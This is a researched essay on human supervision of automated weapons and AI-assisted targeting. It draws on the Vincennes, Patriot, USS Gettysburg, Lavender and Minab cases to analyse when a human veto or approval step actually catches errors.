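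The system's data were nevertheless better than the crew's reports. Fogarty concluded that if the captain had relied on the data alone, he "might not have engaged". The crew did trust the machine in part, since they believed one misleading reading from an identification device. The adviser never looked at the altitude because he trusted his colleagues, and he testified that he "had no reason to doubt them".

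Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, looks for the cause in decisions that contractors and Navy officials made years earlier. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company developing Aegis, pressed for a display that would show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Managers objected that the screen had little space, operators already had too much information, and the radar might not measure changes in altitude well. Without the display, operators had to compare successive altitudes in their heads during combat. Ding adds that in the Navy's tests of Aegis, crews could often guess when and from where a threat would appear.

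The inquiry supports much of this. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time. Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider adding it, and Crowe wanted the screens to also show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. But a better display would not necessarily have saved the airliner, since the current altitude was already available on the adviser's own console.

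Ding also discusses a possible mix-up of track numbers. The system first tracked the airliner as 4474, then as 4131, and later gave 4474 to a distant American aircraft. A crew member who then asked about 4474 would have received the wrong aircraft's data. Fogarty ruled out two aircraft sharing the number 4131, but that does not rule out confusion over 4474. His timeline records an operator selecting 4474 for five seconds when it belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. The Vincennes later reported its target's speed as 445 knots, while the airliner was flying at about 380. The similar speeds suggest a mix-up but do not establish who read which figure, and Fogarty offers other explanations, including stress and a confusion of range with altitude.

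Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports of a descent mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last of these reports might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that any single piece of information would have changed the decision, because the aircraft was approaching, had not answered and might have been connected with the gunboats.

A captain trying to estimate the probability of a mistake would have found conflicting statistics. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the area challenged 150 contacts by radio, and only two were commercial aircraft, which made an airliner seem unlikely. But Fogarty also counted at least 1,775 commercial flights through the region's air traffic control in one week, which made airliners seem common.

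The Vincennes case is weak evidence against a veto in particular, because the captain had to turn a key to fire rather than decide whether to stop an automatic attack. Whether an automatic system would have spared the airliner depends on the rule its commander had set. It would also have shot the airliner down if the rule was to fire at any unidentified aircraft that kept approaching and ignored warnings.

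The captain of the USS Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, also tracked the aircraft and correctly judged that it was not a threat. He considered how far from his ship it would pass, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships and the absence of radar signals. The comparison is not quite fair to the Vincennes, because the Sides was under less pressure and was not in the aircraft's path. But it suggests that the Vincennes crew's failure had much to do with their circumstances.

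### The comparison with an idealised human

Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who perceives accurately, reasons calmly and keeps fear and anger from affecting decisions. Real soldiers are often tired, frightened and overloaded. In one experiment that Heller cites, trained naval officers assessed approaching aircraft in six simulated scenarios. They neglected base rates, gave too much weight to the order in which evidence arrived and favoured information that fitted their conclusions. Experienced officers were as prone to these biases as novices. Heller also cites an experiment in which 59 per cent of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody had positively identified as combatants.

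A supervisor at a console has most of these weaknesses and may also trust the machine too much or too little. Heller argues that training does not reliably remove them, so real-time control would make every attack depend on human judgement under the worst conditions. Heller prefers Mary Cummings's proposal of "meaningful human certification". Before the fighting starts, while they have time to think, people would choose a lawful class of target and verify that the weapon can attack it at least as well as soldiers could.

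Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, argues that whether a weapon works better with a person in the loop is an empirical question, and that sometimes it will not. Testing can also make the oversight illusory. Suppose test operators keep rejecting correct identifications when something resembling a school bus is nearby. Developers may remove the distracting detail from the display so that operators agree with the software more often. The combined system then scores better, but partly because the operator has less information with which to judge independently. If a real school bus appears later, the operator may not see it.

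These arguments show that a human veto needs evidence in its favour, like any other safety device, but not that the supervisor must be more accurate than the machine. In the example of 1,000 engagements, the machine is right 99 per cent of the time and the supervisor about 95 per cent. The supervisor still improves the outcome if wrongful attacks are harmful enough, because the supervisor catches errors that the machine doesn't. The relevant comparison is therefore between the machine alone and the machine with a real, fallible supervisor. Many of the studies that Heller cites do not make this comparison, because they measure people's errors when they judge or shoot for themselves.

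### Shared errors, new conditions and deception

Suppose 100 drones use the same software, and it mistakes one type of farm vehicle for a rocket launcher. Every drone that encounters such a vehicle may attack it, whereas 100 soldiers would probably not all make that mistake. A supervisor who recognises the first error can suspend the whole group, so one correct veto may prevent many wrongful attacks. The 1,000-engagement example does not include this benefit.

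People can share errors too. Three other members of the Vincennes crew supported the report that the airliner was descending, and Crowe noted that they may not have reached this view independently. A second supervisor who sees the same display and hears the same excited voices may add little protection.

Certification is less reliable in unfamiliar conditions. Fogarty found that the Navy's tools for telling friendly from hostile aircraft were designed mainly for the open ocean, whereas the Persian Gulf was crowded and left less time to react. Software can also fail because people run it for longer than its makers expected. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed for this reason and missed a missile that killed 28 American soldiers. A supervisor may notice that conditions have changed since certification, but unfamiliar conditions also impaired the judgement of the Vincennes crew, who were in combat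 for the first time.

An enemy can deliberately make its aircraft look civilian. Fogarty reports that Iranian military aircraft sometimes followed commercial air routes and had used civilian codes. If every airliner sends a civilian code but only one attacker in ten does, an airliner is ten times as likely as an attacker to send one. If half of all attackers imitate airliners, it is only twice as likely. An enemy can exploit an automatic rule that spares any aircraft with a civilian code, and a person may spot the trick from its context. But the same suspicion also endangers real airliners. Crowe reasoned that an attacker might prefer to fly in an air corridor, so the airliner's presence in one did little to protect it.

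### Responsibility for killing

Some critics want a person to decide even if the results are worse. Heller quotes Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, who held that the decision to use force is so grave that "a human being should decide afresh" each time. On this view, using a machine that kills fewer civilians can still wrong the people it kills, because nobody considered whether they in particular should die.

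Heller replies that an autonomous weapon only carries out rules that people gave it, so the people who determined what it may attack have decided to kill. Davidovic likewise sees no important moral difference between choosing one target on certain evidence and defining a group of targets by evidence of the same quality. These arguments answer the objection that no human chose to use force. They are less convincing against Heyns, who asks for a fresh judgement about each attack, because a rule written in advance cannot supply one.

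Human decisions do not guarantee accountability. After the Vincennes shootdown, Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct by US Navy personnel and recommended no disciplinary action. Crist issued a letter of censure to the air-warfare adviser, but the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn.

A veto satisfies Heyns's demand poorly, because an attack can go ahead even if no one has examined the target. People who object to automated killing on these grounds have reason to require human approval before each attack, even where a veto would produce fewer mistakes.

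## Air defence: the longest record of supervised automatic fire

A Patriot crew can set the system to fire only when they approve each engagement, or to fire unless someone objects. Two of the system's mistakes, both during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, led to several official inquiries. The findings provide evidence from crews in combat for testing the critics' premises about time, awareness and trust.

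### What a Patriot crew sees and can stop

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) describes the control station, where two operators work, as the only part of a Patriot battery under direct human control. The radar tracks objects in the air, and the software labels each one as an aircraft, a ballistic missile, an anti-radiation missile (which homes in on a radar's transmissions) or something else. The label depends partly on the object's reply to a coded radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF). The operators see a symbol for each object and can discover a wrong label only if other data or someone on the radio contradicts it.

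John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked with army air-defence systems for more than 35 years. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that in the Patriot missile system's semi-automatic mode, nothing launches until an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator halts it. The crew can abort a missile in flight in either mode. Hawley's main complaint is that automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing. Operators can stop an engagement but have few ways to influence how the software arrives at it.

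One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of error because the alternative was a nuclear strike. Patriot works lower down, in airspace that friendly and civilian aircraft also use. Hawley's early studies suggested that its rules were too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous cases. When Patriot entered service in 1984, army guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode.

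Ballistic missiles changed this policy because engagements with them are too fast and complicated for people to carry out step by step. Crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the army concluded that it worked. Official figures credited Patriot with destroying 79 per cent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel. Bode and Watts note that a congressional report later put Patriot's success rate below 9 per cent. There were also anecdotal reports of near-fratricides. The army nevertheless made automatic engagement the default in its 2002 guidance, according to CSET.

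### The British Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A nearby Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the official inquiry, describes what went wrong.

When the Tornado began its descent towards the base, its flight path matched the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. These criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on the many such missiles available worldwide instead of on those that Iraq was known to have. The air defence crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Bode and Watts point out that narrower criteria may miss a real missile that flies a little slower or at a different angle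 than expected.

The system then sent an IFF query and received no answer. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the airmen did not know because some power failures triggered no cockpit warning. A second type of IFF, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, might have identified the plane, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it.

The crew also had little outside information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that a better view of the surrounding air traffic would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The crew followed the rules for self-defence and fired, and the missile killed both men in the Tornado.

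Americans for Responsible Innovation says the crew in this case had less than ten seconds. The British inquiry, which had access to witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, found that they had about one minute. It added that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed. A minute is much longer than most participants in the driving experiments needed to take in a simple scene. The Tornado case is therefore weak evidence that the crew had too little time to stop the engagement, and better evidence that people will not use the time they have if they are trained to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

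It isn't clear whether the Tornado shootdown was a failed veto. CSET reports that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track. The British summary is consistent with that, since it says the crew launched the missile. Hawley, however, blames both shootdowns on the army's decision to rely on automatic mode. If the crew did approve the launch, a rule requiring human approval was already in force and did not prevent the shootdown.

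### The US Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a "second look" before the system fired again. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, which in effect changed the default from firing to holding fire. The software could still choose a target, but nothing could launch until somebody returned a launcher to ready status.

On 2 April the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. *Machine Failing* adds that when several Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks" of this kind.

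The tactical director, the officer controlling the engagement from battalion headquarters, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant to prepare for a possible launch. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which he either did not know or had forgotten under pressure, so the first launcher to become ready fired. As the interceptor neared the place where the ballistic missile should have been, it switched on its seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

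The safeguard failed because the order to end standby both prepared the launchers and approved whatever engagement the software had waiting. The man who gave the order did not realise that he was approving anything. He also did not have to name a target, which would have forced somebody to look at it, at least briefly.

The crew could still have aborted the interceptor in flight. An army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because, in its view, he had enough evidence to end the engagement after launch. Hawley thinks the board judged in hindsight, and doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18. Their screens showed the target as a ballistic missile. To abort in time, they would have had to work out that this target did not exist and that a friendly aircraft was close enough to be hit instead.

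The US Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without specific approval from its controllers. Hawley observes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get that approval, so the new rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. By luck, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Similar restrictions were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017.

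### Two engagements in eleven

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside experts that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. The system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Eight engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. The two shootdowns of friendly aircraft were therefore 18 per cent of Patriot's 11 engagements.

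*Machine Failing* gives 3 out of 12, or 25 per cent. The additional incident was on 25 March, when a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and the pilot, believing an enemy was about to shoot, destroyed the radar with a missile. Patriot didn't fire, so Hawley's figure of 2 in 11 is the better measure of how often its engagements hit the wrong target. But 11 engagements are too few to estimate the long-run rate precisely. If every engagement carried the same independent risk, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 2 to 52 per cent.

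The Defense Science Board focused more on the number of friendly aircraft in the sky. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of the war, more than 4,000 for each ballistic missile. If the system engaged every real missile and wrongly engaged only one sortie in 20,500, it would fire at nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, which is what happened. If there had been 900 missiles and the same error rate, the two mistakes would have been about 0.2 per cent of all engagements. The board thought the largely automatic procedures suited the heavy missile attacks Patriot was built for but were a poor fit for this war.

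The software mislabelled more tracks than the two shootdowns suggest. Bode and Watts quote a reporter with the Patriot units who described operators seeing false missiles on their screens and wondering whether they were real. Crews presumably held their fire in some cases, but nobody has published a count of the wrong engagements they stopped. Without that count, nobody can calculate what share of the system's errors the crews caught, which would be the best measure of how effective their veto was.

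### Hawley's diagnosis

Hawley was not surprised by the shootdowns. In 1992 he had written a paper warning that the army was heading for trouble by relying on automatic mode. He also argued the point with the people who developed the system and its training, but did not persuade them. After the 2003 inquiry, a technical specialist on the investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened". Hawley says that researchers in his field are good at predicting what kinds of error will occur but very poor at predicting when or how often.

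He first blames the crews' trust in the system. The army encouraged them to believe it without question, and its long run of apparent success since 1991 gave them no reason to check it. This supports the critics' fourth premise, although the crews trusted the system partly because their instructors and commanders told them to.

After 1991 the army also reduced the experience and training of its crews, on the assumption that a more automated system needed less skilled people. The officer who decided to fire on the Tornado was a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training, according to an account by Scharre that Bode and Watts quote. The British inquiry nevertheless described the Patriot crew as "fully trained". Both descriptions can be accurate, because the crew had completed the army's course, but it concentrated on recognising generic threats and did little to prepare them for false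 alarms. The army's own board criticised the training for teaching "rote drills" at the expense of critical thinking.

Hawley argues that a poorly prepared crew turns a supervised weapon into "a de facto fully automated system", whatever its official classification. He is not confident that more preparation would be enough. The general who asked his laboratory to investigate wanted to know how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are very poor at this kind of work and that it is unreasonable to expect them to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

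He places Patriot in what the design researcher Donald Norman calls the "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and full, reliable automation. The software makes too many mistakes to run unsupervised, but it automates so much of the task that operators lose the awareness they need to correct it.

Hawley and the Defense Science Board disagree about what a supervisor can achieve. The board wanted operators to be more involved and have more control, supported by changes to software, displays and training. Hawley thinks closer supervision can also fail. In a saturation attack, when many ballistic missiles arrive at once, operators who distrust the system and insist on checking its work may be overwhelmed.

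Events since 2003 give some support to his pessimism. The army now tells crews that the system can be wrong and teaches them to question its identifications, and training includes situations like those in Iraq. Yet Hawley reports that similar mistakes still occurred during operational tests of new software, particularly when a test departed from the script. He also says that training had not become much longer and that crews still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. It is therefore unclear from the tests whether people are incapable of supervising Patriot or the army has not trained them well enough to do it.

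### Ding's case against the development process

Ding accepts that the crews were inexperienced and too trusting, but argues in *Machine Failing* that the more important decisions came years earlier. Patriot's developers followed a waterfall model, in which they fixed the requirements first, then designed and built the system, and left most testing with operators until the end, when major changes were expensive. Hawley told Ding about an early control panel so sensitive that an insect could land on it and change the settings. Soldiers had to use the panel because the army had already spent the money.

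On this view, crews in 2003 inherited problems that others already knew about. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody fixed the fault or added it to the crews' training. The encrypted IFF had also performed poorly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board wrote that it "remains puzzled" that this weakness had never attracted enough support to be fixed permanently. Ding believes that if developers had consulted operators earlier, they would have seen that units needed classification rules they could adapt to the enemy they faced. The British inquiry's criticism of the broad missile criteria supports him.

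Ding goes further and argues that even more experienced operators probably could not have reduced the risk much, because the IFF problems left them with too little time and information. This is doubtful for the Tornado, because a crew that knew about the false-alarm problem and waited for part of its minute would probably have seen the label change. The argument is stronger for the F/A-18, where the false track gave the crew little reason for suspicion. But the order that released the missile was part of a procedure that commanders had improvised a few days earlier. Better consultation during the 1980s could not have tested that procedure, although it might have produced a display that warned the tactical director what "ready" would do.

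The disagreement is mainly about emphasis, since Hawley also criticises the waterfall model and Ding draws heavily on Hawley's evidence. The British inquiry suggests that neither explanation is sufficient. It lists eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado. The criteria in Patriot's software are one, and firing doctrine and crew training together are another. The other six include the rules of engagement, the battery's isolation, the missing codes, the aircraft's faulty IFF and a flight route set without regard to the batteries' positions. Correcting any one of several factors might have saved the aircraft, but the people at the console could have corrected only a few.

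### Patriot and Aegis

CSET's 2024 case study compares the army's Patriot with the navy's Aegis, two similar systems that can detect, identify and engage targets with varying amounts of human involvement. If organisations shape how much crews trust a machine, the two services should behave differently.

| | Patriot, US Army | Aegis, US Navy |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | By hand or automatic | By hand, or by separate automatic rules that the crew can switch on singly or together |
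| Mode that requires approval | Semi-automatic: the system ranks threats and an operator engages | "Auto SM": the system flags threats and an operator engages |
| Mode that allows a veto | Automatic: the system fires unless halted | "Auto-Special": the system fires unless halted |
| Preferred practice | Automatic engagement as the default, in guidance from 2002 | Human decisions, with several sailors helping to identify a track even in automatic modes |
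| Training | Criticised for rote drills | A 1991 manual warns of faulty equipment and describes training as never-ending |

CSET concludes that the army had a bias towards the system and the navy a bias towards the human. This difference suggests that the technology alone does not determine how people supervise it, since a service can have an automatic mode and still teach its crews to distrust it.

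This comparison can't show that the navy's approach is safer, because CSET does not report how many engagements each system carried out, how many errors each made or how often crews stopped an engagement. The services also had different tasks, and the army preferred automatic fire largely because ballistic missiles left little time to respond. CSET treats the Vincennes incident, in which an Aegis crew shot down an airliner by human decision, as proof that the navy's approach carries its own risks. The training manual dates from three years after the incident, so its warnings may partly reflect what the navy learned from it.

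The manual is also less cautious than the contrast implies. It advises crews to get as many aircraft as possible to examine a contact that does not answer an IFF query, but if time is short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". In the Patriot battery's position, an Aegis crew following this rule might well have shot down the Tornado too.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

A month after CSET published its comparison, an Aegis crew fired on two of its own side's aircraft. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. A few hours earlier, the carrier's aircraft had attacked Houthi forces in Yemen, and the Houthis had replied with drones and cruise missiles. The Gettysburg's crew mistook an F/A-18 returning to the carrier for an anti-ship missile and shot it down, then fired at another F/A-18 about a minute later. The War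 Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the first jet's crew ejected safely and that the second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire.

The navy's investigation found that the captain "had low situational awareness" and that his team in the ship's combat information centre could not help him regain it. The causes resemble those of 2003. The ship's IFF was malfunctioning, and the sailors on watch did not know. Its data link with other ships and aircraft had failed repeatedly, and a landing helicopter had forced the crew to reduce radar coverage until shortly before the engagements. The Gettysburg had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the strike group. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings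 of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) adds that a change of shift was under way and that members of the watch did not understand the plan for the aircraft's return.

Investigators also criticised the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology and for not voicing concerns, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The navy, which CSET describes as preferring human judgement, therefore had a crew with much the same fault as the army's Patriot crews. One case can't show how common this fault is in the navy, but it shows that a general preference for human decisions is not enough to protect a crew that doesn't know its equipment has failed.

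According to the investigation, the captain's decision to fire was to blame, so this was not a case of an automatic launch that nobody stopped. But it shows another way an order to stop can fail. Somebody had noticed the mistake, but the calls to cease fire did not stop the attack because the crew ignored them or did not hear them.

The navy later found that the IFF problem also involved Aegis software on other ships, and said it had spent more than $55 million correcting the system's deficiencies. This is consistent with Ding's argument that operators often discover problems in combat that developers should have found earlier. Investigators still concluded that the captain could have understood and reduced the risks from the faulty equipment and the poorly prepared watch.

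### Whether air defence has made a reduced human role normal

Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air-defence systems and examined four whose crews had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. They argue that decades of gradual upgrades have moved operators from active control to passive supervision and left them with a role that is "minimal but impossibly complex". An operator may have only one button to press, but must understand both the software and the situation to press it correctly.

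Bode and Watts argue that the way air-defence systems are operated has created a norm, a shared understanding of what is appropriate. Armies bought the systems, crews operated them, and officials came to accept a few seconds at a console as human control, though no government announced that it would count. When diplomats began discussing autonomous weapons at the UN in 2014, many of them treated air defence as unproblematic. Bode and Watts fear that any promise of "meaningful human control" will mean no more than the control air-defence crews already have. Hawley reports a similar attitude from inside the army, where officials were satisfied that a weapon was under "positive human control" if there was "a warm body at the system's control station".

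Bode and Watts's case studies are better evidence of poor supervision than of automatic fire. The captain of the Vincennes decided to shoot. A Russian-made Buk system destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people, but the degree of human control was unclear. In January 2020 an Iranian crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing 176 people. The operator had about ten seconds to interpret the data and could not reach his superiors for authorisation. Bode and Watts think he was probably working in manual mode, because an airliner's flight would not have matched the software's profile for a cruise missile. Of these shootdowns, only that of the F/A-18 in 2003 clearly began with an automatic launch.

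Because Bode and Watts chose systems that had failed, their cases also can't show how often supervision succeeds. The claim about a norm needs evidence that governments accept a reduced human role in other weapons because they accepted it in air defence. Bode and Watts make this plausible, but they mostly infer it from what states have built and used. States might equally have accepted automatic fire against missiles because they saw no other way to survive them, without thinking it suitable elsewhere.

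The usual reply, which Bode and Watts themselves set out, is that air-defence systems mostly attack munitions in a known area and a person can override them, so control does not depend entirely on the last few seconds. According to this argument, a ship's defence against incoming missiles sets no precedent for a machine that targets people in a city.

The reply is sound for a system that does work in such surroundings. Hawley considers Safeguard's automatic logic entirely appropriate for its original purpose and accepts a high degree of automation against a saturation attack. But Patriot also had a narrow task in 2003. The Defense Science Board notes that it had no general air-defence role and was there to stop ballistic missiles and protect itself against anti-radiation missiles. Both aircraft were outside that task, and the system engaged them because its software had classified them as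 missiles. The limit on targets depended on the same classification that had failed. In addition, nobody had cleared the airspace around the batteries or given returning aircraft a safe corridor through it.

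## AI-generated target lists: approval at high volume

The critics' argument about vetoes doesn't strictly apply to software that needs a person's approval for each strike. But a long list can overwhelm a reviewer just as a short decision window can, and an officer who approves every target out of habit stops no more mistakes than a supervisor who never uses the veto. The wars in Gaza, Iran and Ukraine provide some evidence on whether approval is enough when software proposes thousands of targets.

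Fatigue was one reason for bringing in the software. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told a congressional committee that when Project Maven began, intelligence analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for tiny anomalies. Maven's engineers wanted software to do the searching and alert the analysts. Such software spares analysts a long monitoring task that people do poorly, but it can send them possible targets faster than they can judge them.

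### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that Israel used a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza. The six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers it cited said that early in the war, personnel often spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was male. According to *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), the main charge is that people acted as a "rubber stamp" despite evidence that Lavender was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time.

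An officer who spent 20 seconds on each name would get through 180 in an hour, and at a 10 percent error rate about 18 of them would be wrong. Checking the target's sex would catch few of these mistakes, because it would miss any civilian man the system had wrongly marked. A much longer check would help only if the officer could see why the system had marked the target.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) calls the reporting politically contested. Israeli personnel in one experiment were warier of intelligence from a machine than from a human, which also counts against assuming that they defer to software by default.

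The two accounts are partly compatible, because a rule can require independent examination while officers under pressure spend 20 seconds on it. Approval logs showing how long officers took and how often they refused would largely settle the matter, but the military has not published them.

### The school in Minab

The American and Israeli war against Iran began on 28 February 2026. According to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, and 13,000 within a month. One of the first day's targets was an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission concluded that a US airstrike hit the school with two cruise missiles and killed 157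 people, 123 of them children. Iranian state media put the toll at 182. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

The school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post investigation carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer, used satellite images to show that a wall had separated the school from the base since 2015. A play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. Yet American officers created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to New York Times reporting cited by Human Rights Watch (2026). Human Rights Watch argues that the US military clearly failed in its duty to take all feasible precautions to avoid harming civilians.

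In 2019 an analyst recorded the change in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool had no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating the database. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late.

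Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cites sources who said senior commanders bypassed more general warnings that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". The warnings appeared in the Pentagon's platform for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

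Commanders would have learned from the analyst's lost note that this building had become a school. The alerts showed only that the information was old, which may have been true of many targets, so commanders would have had to order a fresh look to learn more. If Cohen's sources are right, the commanders had been told to doubt the data and went ahead anyway. That is a different failure from the one in the critics' fourth premise, in which trust in a machine suppresses doubt.

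### What is known about AI's part

Bloomberg's investigation, as EconoTimes summarises it, makes the strongest case that AI contributed. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven then listed it among its recommended targets. They also said that some personnel at US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The Washington Post's sources similarly said that during planning Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

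Other sources give AI a smaller role. A former senior defence official told the Post that the site was probably already on a target list, because the United States had planned for a war with Iran for decades. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* adds that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets rather than fixed sites it has already identified. These accounts are compatible with Bloomberg's, since software can recommend a building that was already on a list.

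Poor image recognition, a known weakness of Maven, does not explain the strike. According to Pentagon figures published in 2024 and quoted by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly roughly 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Newer versions may well be more accurate. Even a perfect image classifier would not have prevented the strike if planners took the building's identity from the database and nobody compared it with a recent picture.

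The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. None of these accounts suggests otherwise, and Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans will always decide what to shoot. The open questions are about what happened before that decision. When The New York Times (2026) reported on the preliminary inquiry, people briefed on it could not yet explain why officers had used outdated information or who had failed to verify it. It is also unclear whether Central Command carried out target vetting (an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence), how long anyone spent on the school's entry, and whether Maven's ranking brought the strike forward to the first day. As of late November, the Pentagon had not published its findings.

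The best-supported explanation of AI's role is that it increased the pace. Three people familiar with vetting told the Post that the operation's speed and scale may have kept older targets from being rechecked. Another said the volume of data and targets could have overwhelmed the intelligence analysts responsible. According to Bloomberg, Maven cut the time needed to draw up proposed target lists from hours to minutes. If updating old records did not speed up as much, commanders could plan strikes faster than anyone could confirm what was at the coordinates.

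Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. AI that copies the existing process can produce such errors faster. Lewis thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine makes the decision. By that standard, Central Command was slow to learn. According to Cohen's sources, it "locked down" what investigators had learned from interviews, although commanders still launching strikes could have used the information to avoid similar mistakes.

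### Could a last-second veto have caught the error?

A supervisor watching the missiles, with the authority to stop them, would have seen a display showing an approved military target and a missile on course to hit it. There might have been time to intervene, because controllers can redirect some Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. But when the database is wrong about what a building is, a supervisor relying on that display cannot tell an attack on the wrong building from a successful attack.

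To veto the strike, the supervisor would have needed information from outside the targeting system. Parents were hurrying to the school to collect their children when the missiles struck, and live video of the entrance might have shown them. Without such video, an extra five seconds or even five minutes for the final decision would probably not have changed the outcome.

An analyst could have discovered the mistake much more easily before launch. Besides the satellite images, a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school, according to Reuters reporting cited by Semafor. These checks would have taken minutes, and planners prepared their lists over weeks when nobody was under fire, so there was time for careful work.

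### How many reviewers 1,000 targets need

One person reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have about 86 seconds for each. The table shows how many people longer reviews would require.

| Time per target | Total reviewer-hours | People at work at all times | Eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 seconds | 24 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 minutes | 83 | 3 to 4 | 11 |
| 15 minutes | 250 | 10 to 11 | 32 |
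| 30 minutes | 500 | 21 | 63 |

These figures assume that reviewers never pause. If they spend only 70 per cent of each shift reviewing, the level above which performance fell in the studies of drone operators, then spending five minutes on each target takes 15 shifts instead of 11. If two people review each target separately, the total doubles to 30 shifts, which is still a small number for a force able to strike 1,000 targets in a day.

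Reviewers can also check targets before the day of the attack. If planners had two weeks, five people working eight hours a day could spend half an hour on each of the 1,000 targets. According to the Israeli military, the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites before the war, so another 500 hours would have been a modest addition. But planners added hundreds of locations in the final weeks, which would have left reviewers less time.

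Commanders planning a bombing campaign can allow more time per target by hiring more reviewers or striking fewer targets on the first day, whereas a Patriot crew cannot delay an incoming ballistic missile. The shortage of time per target in Iran was therefore largely a result of choices. A fast campaign did reduce Iran's ability to strike back, and a mobile missile launcher may be gone within the hour, but these reasons for speed are much weaker for a fixed building that had been in the database for years. Commanders could have attacked the launchers quickly and held off on striking any building whose record was out of date.

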